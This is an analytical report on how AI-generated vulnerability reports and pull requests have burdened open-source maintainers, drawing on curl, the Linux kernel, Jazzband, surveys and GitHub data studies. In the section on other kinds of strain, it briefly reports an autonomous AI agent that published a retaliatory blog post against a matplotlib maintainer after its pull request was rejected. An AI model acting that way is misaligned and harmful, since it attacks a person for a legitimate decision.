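The team considered dismissing all LOW-severity reports, but the CVE system made this difficult. The team has the authority to issue CVEs for flaws in curl, and it assesses and grades every report itself (Stenberg, 2026, *a CVE dispute*). If it refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, however, the reporter can appeal, and someone else will issue it.

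In July, curl turned away all vulnerability reports, and Stenberg knew of no resulting harm. That is only limited evidence against reading every report, because a break with a fixed end delays fixes, whereas a permanent refusal would leave flaws in place. Even a short delay could matter. If somebody without a support contract had found the HIGH flaw in early July, curl would not have dealt with it until August.

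### Handling minor flaws in public

On 26 October curl began asking people to report LOW or MEDIUM severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. Reports of HIGH or CRITICAL flaws stay private on HackerOne. Anyone who is unsure can still use HackerOne, and the team will tell them if the report should go to GitHub instead. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says that over the previous few years the team could quickly place more than 90% of reports below HIGH.

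Curl already published fixes for minor flaws before a release, but without mentioning security. Now the report is also public from the start, so an attacker may read a description of the flaw, and sometimes a working demonstration, before a fix exists. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He sees little risk of a researcher publishing a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find. But he also says that AI tools are bad at judging severity, so researchers' past behaviour may not be a reliable guide.

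In return, Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess claims, check patches and improve advisories. Handling a report in public takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Researchers already run AI tools on each newly published fix to look for gaps or similar mistakes, and if they can see the fix earlier, they may find these before the release. A label marks each report that still needs a verdict. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that anyone may comment and that the team will reconsider a decision if someone makes a convincing case against it.

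The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools often combine curl's options until something unexpected happens, even if no real program would use that combination. Stenberg now wants to reject more of these reports, because issuing a CVE for them creates work for curl and its users without protecting anyone. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste long AI-generated explanations.

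Pull requests made at least partly with AI had also risen steeply over the previous month or so. Their quality varied, and some contributors replied to the maintainers with long generated explanations, perhaps because they did not understand their own changes. In October curl therefore limited each person to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg would rather have contributors finish each change properly before sending another. The limit applies to everyone, so the maintainers do not need to work out who has used AI.

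### Forty-five findings in one email

Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, had found and reported the HIGH flaw. Stenberg wrote in his email of 14 November 2026 that he therefore thought it could be useful to join the company's OSS-Scanner programme. Anthropic uses its own computers to scan important open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends each project the results.

On 5 November curl received an automated email that announced 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and the rest LOW. Stenberg spread the work of filing them as public issues over several days, to soften the impact on the team. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

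| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The patch suggested in the wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem in the code, so even a perfect filter for invented reports would have removed very few of them.

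The scanner did much worse at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. About 43% of all reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, roughly half the share in this batch. Curl's stricter standard accounts for some of the difference, since the maintainers might have accepted a few more findings as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Many of the findings came with a suggested patch, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right. More often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results on 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. The team had not yet looked at another 23 findings in the same email, all of which Anthropic had classed as ordinary bugs.

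Stenberg considered many of the 45 problems rather theoretical, because no user had ever run into them. He said it would be reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings stayed this trivial. But curl had asked for the scan, and he thought that without it, somebody else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

An earlier scan, in May, had given a similar result on a smaller scale. It used Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had initially withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the results, which included five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded at the time that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.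 His conclusion rested on one scan of one project, and a few months later Anthropic found curl's first HIGH vulnerability since 2023.

A second OSS-Scanner batch arrived in early December with 25 findings, all rated LOW. The curl team was due to publish a release on 9 December, so it put off the whole batch until afterwards, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026. The team already had 19 CVEs to publish with that release and 43 patches to adapt to three older versions of curl that it keeps secure.

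More people than ever were contributing code by then, many of them for the first time. Stenberg welcomed this and thought AI had given many of them the help and confidence they needed. But the maintainers still reviewed every contribution themselves, so he had to spend more time on reviews. Most vulnerability reports now went straight to GitHub, which made them harder to count, and he gave no new daily rate to compare with October's.

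### How typical curl is

Few projects attract as much attention as curl. Stenberg estimates that perhaps thirty billion copies are in use, so finding a flaw in it brings some prestige. Outside experts have audited the code five times, and the maintainers run several AI scanners on it themselves. Those scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026, which probably left fewer easy flaws for others to find. A project that has never used such tools might receive fewer reports, but a larger share of them might describe serious flaws.

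Curl is also better equipped than most projects to cope, with a full-time leader, a seven-person security team and customers who pay for support. Far fewer reports could overwhelm a lone volunteer. The July break may be harder for other projects to copy, because curl could keep supporting its paying customers while it turned everyone else away.

The figures have limits. Nearly all of them come from Stenberg, who often wrote during the busiest periods, and some cover only one week. The confirmation rate depends on the team's own standard for a vulnerability, which became stricter during 2026.

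None of this affects the comparison between 2025 and 2026 much. The confirmation rate roughly tripled between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and invented reports almost disappeared, but the maintainers still had more work than they could manage.

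## What maintainers of other projects report

Maintainers of other projects have described similar pressure, mostly in announcements, interviews, surveys and mailing-list posts. Few give figures as detailed as Stenberg's, but their accounts help show which of curl's problems are common and which depend on how a project is run.

### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel's security list

Linux kernel developers receive vulnerability reports on a private mailing list. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, the developer Willy Tarreau says the list received two or three reports a week in about 2024. The number later rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. By April 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, or roughly 35 to 70 a week. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

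Much like curl, the kernel therefore received a flood of worthless reports first and then many valid ones. Developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, also received worthless reports. In a thread on the kernel developers' social network, one of them described at least four such submissions to systemd's bug bounty in two weeks. Some included steps for reproducing the flaw that used nonexistent commands.

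Tarreau also noticed that the list was now getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds complained about these duplicates in May, in a post that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes. He wrote that people on the list spent all their time forwarding reports to the right developer or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month ago.

Torvalds partly blamed the private list, because reporters cannot see each other's messages and so cannot tell that a report is a duplicate. He also argued that keeping these bugs secret serves little purpose, because if one person has found a bug with an AI tool, others probably have too. According to new kernel documentation, the security team has seen several researchers find the same bugs at the same time, often on the same day. The argument is weaker when someone has an unusually capable private tool, because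 other people might not be able to repeat the findings for months.

The documentation gives another cause, which has little to do with AI. Most bugs reported to the security team are ordinary ones that people mistake for security flaws because they don't know the kernel's threat model (the kinds of attack the kernel is supposed to withstand).

Torvalds wanted AI-found bugs handled in public, which would let careful reporters check for duplicates first. This will help less with careless reporters. *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026) points out that maintainers were already directing people to public discussions those people had never bothered to read.

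### The end of Jazzband

Jazzband was a collective of Python developers in which every member could sort issues, merge pull requests and push changes directly to a project's code. Over ten years it grew to 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close.

In the closing statement, Jazzband (2026), Leidel wrote that AI-generated spam had made open membership untenable. He had designed Jazzband on the assumption that the worst likely outcome was someone accidentally merging the wrong pull request. He no longer thought he could safely give every newcomer the same access. Jazzband's problem differed from curl's. The project nominally had thousands of potential reviewers, but the open access that made this possible also made each new member a risk.

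Leidel also described older problems. Every project transfer, change of permissions and decision about infrastructure went through him. As early as 2017, people had questioned whether this could last, and in 2021 he said in a public talk that there was no sustainable solution without serious money. He planned to raise funds and build a larger management team, but neither happened. Volunteers offered to help and later stepped back, which he attributed to his own failure to organise their work. Projects that needed administrator access had to wait, and some left.

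His evidence about AI is thinner. He cites curl's confirmation rate and a figure that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests meets project standards, but doesn't say how many AI submissions Jazzband received. He also praises Django Commons, a similar group for projects that use the Django web framework. It has five administrators and 15 active projects, including several it took over from Jazzband. Django Commons presumably gets AI spam too, so Jazzband's dependence on one person probably explains much of why only Jazzband closed.

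Jazzband's *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) schedules the transfer of projects to new homes for June to December 2026. Any project without an active lead or a willing recipient goes into an archive. Leidel knew of no equivalent to Django Commons for the rest of Jazzband's projects, such as pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month.

### Other kinds of strain

Maintainers of Godot, an open-source video game engine, reported severe exhaustion and loss of morale in early 2026 because of low-quality AI-generated pull requests, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). This source is a short entry in a database of AI incidents, with a summary written by an AI system. It is reasonable evidence that Godot's maintainers complained, but poor evidence of how many submissions they received or what else contributed to their exhaustion.

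After matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a blog post in retaliation against a maintainer, according to daily.dev's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?* Rejected human contributors have also attacked maintainers in public. But an agent can write such a post as easily as it writes code, so a maintainer who closes many agents' pull requests could face many attacks, though one incident isn't enough to tell how likely that is.

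Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the Ruby programming language's package manager, RubyGems, told LeadDev that vulnerability reports had increased tenfold and that none had been valid in months, though many looked valid at first glance. He estimated that reviewing 20 to 50 reports in a week could take a full day, where the work had previously taken perhaps 15 minutes. If a full day means eight hours, review time grew about 32-fold while the number of reports grew tenfold, so each report took about three times as long. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the burden grew because reports were more convincing as well as more numerous.

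Ruby Central was considering ending its bounty. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, had already shut down or restricted its programme over similar concerns.

Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, worries most about maintainers who handle reports alone. RedMonk quotes him warning that someone who doesn't know how common AI-generated reports are may waste a lot of time before recognising one. Volunteers who lose time this way, on work they don't enjoy, may burn out or give up security work. The sole maintainer of a package has nobody on the project to ask whether a report looks familiar, while a member of curl's team can ask six colleagues.

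### The Linux Foundation's survey

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Linux kernel and many other projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Its report, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (October 2026), estimates that one in four incoming pull requests is AI slop. For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate is 31%.

These numbers are averages of people's impressions. Only 111 respondents answered the question (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*), and even fewer can have answered it for large projects. If the survey simply averaged the answers, a project with ten pull requests a month counted as much as one with a thousand, so the result is not the share of all pull requests that are slop.

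It is also unclear exactly what people were estimating. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter), a summary by the foundation's head of research, describes the submissions as both low-quality and AI-generated. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes them as low-quality or AI-generated, which would include sound pull requests written with AI and bad ones written entirely by hand.

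Among all maintainers, 59% reported more contributions since generative AI became common, compared with 69% in large projects. In large projects, 64% also said that reviews now took longer. Carter explains that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's architecture. A large project has more people, but its ability to cope depends on how many submissions each reviewer has to judge, and a well-known project attracts more submissions from strangers.

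Burnout was the most common concern about AI-assisted work among maintainers of large projects, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions, at 60%. In smaller projects, quality still came first. In a survey this small, a gap of three percentage points represents a handful of people at most, so the order could easily differ in another sample. It is safer to conclude that most maintainers of large projects worry about both.

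Burnout also has other causes. In an Intel survey that LeadDev cites, 26% of respondents named burnout as a challenge, while 36% named documentation and helping newcomers get started. Jason Brooks of Red Hat, which sells open-source software, told LeadDev that reviewers' time had always been scarce and that AI was making the shortage worse.

Of the 119 people who answered a question about policy, 35% said that their project formally allowed AI-assisted work and 10% said that their project banned it. Another 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had none and no plans for one. If a ban counts as a policy, 45% had one, although the foundation's headline figure is only one project in three. About a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions.

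According to Zorz, six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. The true share who check their code this carefully may be lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence and careless contributors are probably less likely to fill in a survey about open source.

Most contributors could be careful even if a quarter of pull requests are slop. Suppose that 95 people each send one careful pull request and five people each send six careless ones. The careless 5% of contributors account for 30 of the 125 pull requests, or 24%. AI makes this kind of imbalance more likely because people who spend less time checking their work can submit more pull requests.

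The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which also sponsored the survey. People who follow these channels may be more involved in large, company-backed projects than the typical maintainer. The lone volunteers Larson worries about may be hard to reach this way.

### Six recurring complaints

Afroz and colleagues looked for common complaints in 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for mentors, who guide newcomers at open-source organisations. The table shows how many passages they assigned to each of six themes.

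| Theme | Reddit | Blogs | Mentors' list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More submissions than people can review | 16 | 20 | 41 | 77 |
| Plausible submissions of poor quality | 11 | 7 | 17 | 35 |
| Projects closing channels or restricting newcomers | 7 | 15 | 11 | 33 |
| Contributors who submit once and disappear | 8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Rewards that encourage mass submission | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Exhausted maintainers and mentors | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |

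Some of the poor submissions involved more than bad code. One mentor received AI-generated screenshots of a user interface that did not exist. Another described someone who opened a nonsensical AI-generated issue and then sent a pull request to fix it. The pull request deleted large blocks of code to improve performance, which broke the project.

Several people blamed incentives outside the projects. In a difficult job market, a long public record of contributions looks good on a CV, and AI makes it easy to lengthen. This complaint was common on Reddit and in blogs but appeared only once on the mentors' list. Mentors may know less about what motivates strangers, or may have had more urgent things to discuss.

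Afroz and colleagues argue that the themes form a sequence in which low-quality submissions arrive in large numbers, rewards encourage more of them, reviewers wear out, and projects then restrict access. Mentors reported each of the later steps. One organisation stopped assigning issues, and another blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Several groups within the Python community took a year off from mentoring because of burnout.

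The counts don't reliably show how common each problem is. The researchers found the blog posts and Reddit threads by searching for phrases such as "AI-generated pull requests" and "low-quality contributions", which will mostly turn up complaints. They read all the discussions on the mentors' list from 2022 to 2026, but kept only the relevant ones. The sources also overlap with well-known cases. One blog post mentions seven reports within 16 hours, which is what happened at curl in January 2026. When several bloggers discuss the same project, their posts can look like separate evidence of a general trend.

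### Mistakes that used to help newcomers learn

Mentors on the list also described a loss that submission counts don't show. A newcomer's first pull request often contains mistakes, and an experienced reviewer can learn a lot from them. Someone who puts a check in the wrong place, for example, may have misunderstood which part of the program handles that data. The reviewer can then explain the design, and the newcomer's next attempt will probably be better.

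When a newcomer submits code written by a language model, its mistakes no longer show what the newcomer believes. A mistake may only be the model's guess about something on which the newcomer has no opinion, and even when the code is correct, the newcomer may not understand any of it. One mentor told the mailing list that patches used to show where contributors were confused and which design decisions they had struggled with, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

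Another mentor had enjoyed reviewing first attempts, even bad ones, because they were a genuine effort to learn, but said reviewing now felt like "free work for robots to validate their code". A careful explanation is worth writing if the newcomer will remember it and may later review other people's work. If the newcomer pastes it into a chatbot and sends back the answer, the patch may improve without the project gaining a better contributor.

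Mentors can still ask newcomers to explain their code or talk through a design before coding. That recovers some of the lost information but takes more time than reading a patch. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But Zorz reports that more maintainers said new contributors now need extra mentoring than said they need less. Both can be true if AI gets people to their first pull request sooner, before they have learned much about the project.

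Open-source projects depend on some newcomers staying to share the reviewing. If mentors give up, reviewers save time immediately, but the project may have fewer reviewers a few years later. These accounts can't show whether that has happened yet, because AI-written first contributions have been common only since about 2025 and a new maintainer can take years to train. It would help to know whether people who started with AI go on to review others' work as often as people who started without it.

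### Maintainers who find AI useful

Many of the maintainers who complain about AI also value it. Torvalds complained about the kernel's list, but in the same post he called AI tools "great" as long as they help. He asked people who find a bug with AI to also read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the tool produced.

Maintainers also use AI to help review contributions. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers surveyed did so, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who used AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40% and roughly halved the time they spent writing code. But about one in five developers said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

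The saving in review time seems to contradict the report by 64% of large-project maintainers that reviews now take longer, but the two questions probably measured different things. A tool can shorten the time needed to read a given change while changes become larger and arrive more often, or while contributors need more rounds of correction. People also judge unreliably how much time a tool saves them, since they rarely do the same task both with and without it.

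In the same survey, 53% of maintainers said that AI had not improved trust within their community, and 13% said that it had. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind many projects for running software in the cloud, asked people in its projects whether contributors should have to disclose AI assistance. More than half said always, and another 20% said in specific cases. The foundation took this to mean that maintainers accept AI-assisted code but want to adjust how carefully they review it.

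The developer Frenck, in *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, thinks that projects should put their limited energy into better tests, smaller changes and making maintainers feel safe to refuse work that isn't ready, rather than into detecting AI use. These measures also help against poor human contributions. He sees little in common between a passer-by who tells an agent to fix an issue and pastes in the result and an experienced developer who uses AI with care. GitHub believes that most contributors act in good faith, but that even well-meant submissions can overwhelm a project when there are enough of them.

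### Guessing who used AI

Most of these accounts depend on someone judging that a submission came from AI, which is often only a guess. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that contributors disclosed AI use in just 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, including 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. In the Linux Foundation's survey, about one contributor in five said they never mention their AI use. The survey's respondents seem more open about AI than the people whose work gets flagged, which is another reason to doubt that the respondents are typical.

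When contributors don't disclose whether they used AI, some maintainers judge by style alone. A maintainer who has read a hundred generated reports may be very good at this, but usually nobody tells them when they are wrong. If they close a beginner's awkward patch as slop, the beginner may leave without correcting them.

Maintainers can also mistake AI-generated work for human work, and that error is just as hard to notice. The isolated maintainers Larson describes may spend hours on generated reports without realising what they are, and a careful contributor can edit AI-written code until it looks like their own. The Linux Foundation's 25% could therefore be too high or too low. The answers about longer reviews and larger queues are more reliable because maintainers can notice both without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

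## What counts of pull requests and issues show

Maintainers who complain in public may not be typical, but GitHub's records also cover projects whose maintainers have never complained. Researchers can use these records to count how many submissions arrive and how many of them maintainers accept. The counts show a modest average change and very large differences between projects.

### Pull requests in 294 popular projects

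Afroz and colleagues sorted maintainers' complaints into themes and also checked whether the same problems appear in project records. They selected 294 repositories from an online directory of projects that advertise tasks for beginners. Each had at least 5,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub), at least 100 contributions a year and no long gaps in activity. These repositories received about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues between January 2023 and December 2025.

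No comparable group of projects was unaffected by AI in 2025, so the researchers compared the projects with their own past. They used a Bayesian structural time series model, which estimated the usual level and variation of each weekly figure from 2023 and 2024 data, then projected the figure through 2025 as if nothing had changed. The table shows the average weekly difference between the actual and projected figures. "One-time" contributors made exactly one submission to a project, and "recurring" contributors made more.

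| Measure | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +520 (+6.8%) | +497 (+6.9%) | +25 (+5.8%) |
| Share merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues | −431 (−8.1%) | −453 (−12.4%) | +58 (+4.0%) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the rise in issues from one-time contributors. The percentages are relative, so the 1.06% fall in the overall merge rate is only about one percentage point.

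An extra 520 pull requests a week is fewer than two per repository, on top of the roughly 26 projected for each. Some projects had a far larger increase. Kibana, Elastic's data-visualisation tool, averaged 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025.

### Who sent the extra pull requests

Recurring contributors sent about 95% of the extra pull requests, which complicates the common account that one-time contributors are flooding projects with generated code. Many of the extra requests probably came from regular developers using AI to write more code, as Perl's maintainers did when they produced 575 pull requests in three weeks. Recurring contributors' merge rate fell only slightly, so their part of the increase seems to consist more of valid contributions than worthless ones.

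But the "recurring" group includes maintainers, company employees and regular volunteers, as well as strangers who send two generated pull requests in one afternoon and never return. The study can't show how many of the extra pull requests came from each kind of contributor.

One-time contributors had by far the largest fall in merge rate. The published figures imply that maintainers merged about 40% of these contributors' pull requests, compared with an expected rate of about half. That is a serious loss for newcomers, but one-time contributors sent only about one in 18 pull requests. The lower merge rate and slightly higher volume together left roughly 50 more of their pull requests unmerged each week across the whole sample, or about one more every six weeks for a typical repository.

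Afroz and colleagues interpret the lower merge rates as a sign of lower quality. Maintainers may also have become stricter, or had less time to help newcomers fix promising changes. Pull requests from late 2025 had less time to be merged before the researchers collected the data, which may also have lowered the rate slightly.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group, which is odd because the mix of contributors barely changed. The figures are probably slightly inconsistent because the model projected each one separately. The completion rates for issues have the same problem.

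### A cutoff at the start of 2025

Afroz and colleagues treated 1 January 2025 as the start of the AI surge because complaints from all their sources were concentrated in that year. Developers had already been using AI for years, so the projections include some of its influence. Use also grew during 2025, so the yearly average mixes quieter early months with busier later ones. Anything else that changed that year, such as the general growth of GitHub, also counts towards the difference. The researchers acknowledge this, and they could not see which contributors had used AI.

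A placebo test set the start of the surge at January 2024, when nothing special happened, so a sound model should find no effect. The pull request figures passed, but the issue figures failed, so issues had already begun to depart from their earlier pattern before 2025. The 8.1% fall in issues is therefore weak evidence about the AI surge. It could partly reflect users asking an AI tool for help instead of contacting the project, as Koren and colleagues predict, but the study didn't test this.

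Issues also rose sharply near the end of 2025, which the yearly average doesn't show, and the share of issues completed fell most steeply then. Afroz and colleagues suggest that coding assistants improved first and that tools that scan code and write bug reports came later. Projects also had less time to deal with the newest issues.

Because the study was about human participation, the researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots. This removed routine automated updates, but also pull requests that AI agents opened from their own bot accounts. Pull requests that agents opened through a user's personal account stayed in the data. The count therefore probably understates the growth in agents' pull requests.

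The data also end too early to show the full effect of a sharp acceleration in development with agents, which GitHub (2026), in an update by its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, says began in the second half of December 2025. The company had started to expand its capacity tenfold in October 2025, but by February 2026 it thought it would need thirty times its existing scale.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

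The study by Raskin and colleagues covers the period up to the end of July 2026. They searched the titles and labels of pull requests in 10,000 popular, mature repositories for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests that maintainers, their bots or occasionally the contributors themselves had flagged.

The earliest of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and for the next year there were never more than five in a month. There were 50 in October 2025 and 62 in January 2026, then 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. These three months account for more than half of the total. Some of this growth may reflect wider use of the word "slop", since a maintainer who closed such pull requests silently in 2025 might have labelled them "slop" a year later.

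Flagged pull requests were also very unevenly distributed. Fewer than 1% of the repositories had any, and half of those had fewer than five. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. So much of the data comes from these two that their maintainers' habits strongly affect the overall results.

More than half of the 1,074 accounts that sent flagged pull requests sent only one, although one account sent 52. Click received 291 of these pull requests from 256 accounts, so if its maintainers had banned every account after its first, they would have prevented at most 35.

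The typical flagged pull request was small, with one commit (a saved set of changes), two changed files and 33 added lines. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, which found the same typical number of commits and files, so size alone would be a poor way to detect slop. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an existing issue, so most senders at least appeared to be working on a reported problem.

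Maintainers merged about 85% of the pull requests in the older study but only 11 of the 1,786 flagged ones. This difference is unsurprising, because people who call a pull request slop have usually decided to reject it. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, though a few slow cases raised the average to 3.25 days. A typical rejected pull request received one comment, and only 4% of senders protested.

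A submission that a maintainer closes quickly with one comment probably took little effort to review. The most work may come from plausible submissions that maintainers read carefully, discuss and test, and that nobody ever labels as slop.

Maintainers closed 90% of the rejected pull requests themselves, and bots closed about 6%. The most common stated reason, given in 141 cases, was that the sender had broken the project's AI policy. In 122 cases the changes made no sense to the maintainer, and in 82 the maintainer objected to the sender's profile, for example because a new account had opened many pull requests in a short time. Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three cases.

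In Raskin and colleagues' table, only about a quarter of flagged pull requests were closed without a reason, although their text says most were. The maintainers of Transformers and Click gave no reason in about 45% of cases, compared with about 10% elsewhere. Fatigue or a deliberate policy of not arguing with senders could explain the silence.

The researchers regard their total as a lower bound because it omits deleted items and slop that maintainers never labelled. Seven flagged pull requests disappeared between the search and the reading. But some of the flagged changes may have been sound, so the total is not a strict minimum.

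### Copilot and the most active developers

*AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI changes the way experienced developers divide their time, which neither of the studies above measures. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was released in June 2021 and at first officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The paper compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference in how they changed shows Copilot's effect.

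The researchers defined core developers as the quarter who had made the most commits before the release. Afterward, these developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own than expected. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which suggests that the first versions were somewhat worse or that reviewers asked for more changes.

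The extra reviews alone probably don't explain why core developers wrote less code. Before Copilot, an average core developer reviewed 166 pull requests and made 976 commits a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that after Copilot, the average developer did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year. Ten reviews would rarely take as long as 164 commits, although the other reviews may also have taken longer. Developers may also have put more work into each commit or moved to projects outside the study.

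The evidence for the extra reviewing is also weaker than that for the drop in commits. In the main regression, the difference in reviewing between core and other developers is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot. In 2021 and 2022, Copilot mostly suggested code while a person was typing, so the results may not apply to agents that write whole pull requests.

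### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents often leave visible marks on their work, so researchers can compare many of their pull requests with human ones. But merge rates are hard to interpret because the person who merges an agent's change is often the one who set the agent to work.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studies Copilot's automated reviewer, which comments on proposed changes. It finds that maintainers merge a larger share of pull requests from humans than from bots. At any given moment, a bot's pull request that the tool had reviewed was 21.5% less likely to be merged than pull requests it had not reviewed. This doesn't show that automated review caused delays or rejections, since projects may use the tool more often on difficult changes.

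According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied took less time to merge, on average, than human ones. Those from four of the five also drew more comments. The shorter times may partly reflect smaller and better-defined tasks. Time to merge also leaves out every rejected pull request, so a project could merge simple agent-written changes within minutes and still spend days reviewing bad ones.

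Some quick merges involved no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that at first more than half of agents' pull requests went unreviewed, but by February 2026 about 12% did. The share for human pull requests stayed near 14%. The sample includes only projects with pull requests from agents, so projects that refuse agents' work are probably missing.

AI agents can review a pull request without a person taking part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Of the agent-written ones, 71% received a review, but AI agents did all the reviewing in 58% of those cases, and humans did it alone in only 8%. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. Higher review coverage could therefore come mostly from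 AI reviewers and add little to maintainers' work or their knowledge of the code.

When an agent writes the code, some human reviewers partly direct the work as well as judging it. About 26% of human review comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

### GitHub's totals

The growth across GitHub as a whole is much larger than in the 294 projects. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, or about 108 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which summarises GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). A year earlier the monthly figure was 43 million, according to heise's *GitHub*.

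Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of new pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. They drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million in March to roughly 160 million in September. Some of those probably involved agents too, because GitHub describes its count of agent use as a minimum (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Agents' pull requests changed several files more often than the rest did (87% compared with 79%).

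Most open-source maintainers never see most of the activity counted in GitHub's totals. The totals include private repositories, where companies review their own employees' work. Even in public repositories, many people use agents on personal projects and merge the resulting pull requests themselves, which raises the totals without giving any other maintainer something to review.

*Agent Trends*, which tracks only public pull requests, found signs of an agent in about 21% of its sample through the end of October 2026, roughly half of GitHub's figure for all repositories. The two trackers may detect agents differently, so private repositories may not explain the whole gap.

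GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* comes closer to measuring contributions from outsiders. It counts the code uploads and pull requests that developers send to public repositories in other economies. These grew by 16% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. That is well above the 6.8% that Afroz and colleagues found for 2025, but the two figures measure different things and a single quarter can be unusual.

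Human contributions to critical open-source projects may have stopped growing. AI World found that human-authored work on these projects rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 contributions within a few months, probably with help from AI tools, then fell for two months in a row after March 2026. If human contributions kept falling and agent contributions kept growing at these rates, agents would write more pull requests than humans within a year, but two months of decline are a weak basis for this forecast.

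### Small averages and overloaded projects

Even a 6.8% increase can overload a project that is already busy. If the imaginary project from the queueing model, which can review 5 submissions a day, normally receives 4 a day, the increase raises the average time to a decision from 1 day to about 1.4. If it normally receives 4.5, the average rises from 2 days to more than 5. At any project already using more than about 94% of its capacity, the backlog would grow indefinitely. An average increase in pull requests doesn't show how many projects were that close to their limit.

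A project can also become overloaded by losing reviewers. *Repo Health Metrics* (2026) tracks several large projects, including the runtime for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Between a peak in 2023 and June 2026, the runtime project lost about 28% of its active maintainers, while the number of pull requests held steady. Each remaining maintainer therefore had about 39% more pull requests, a far larger increase than the average rise in submissions during 2025.

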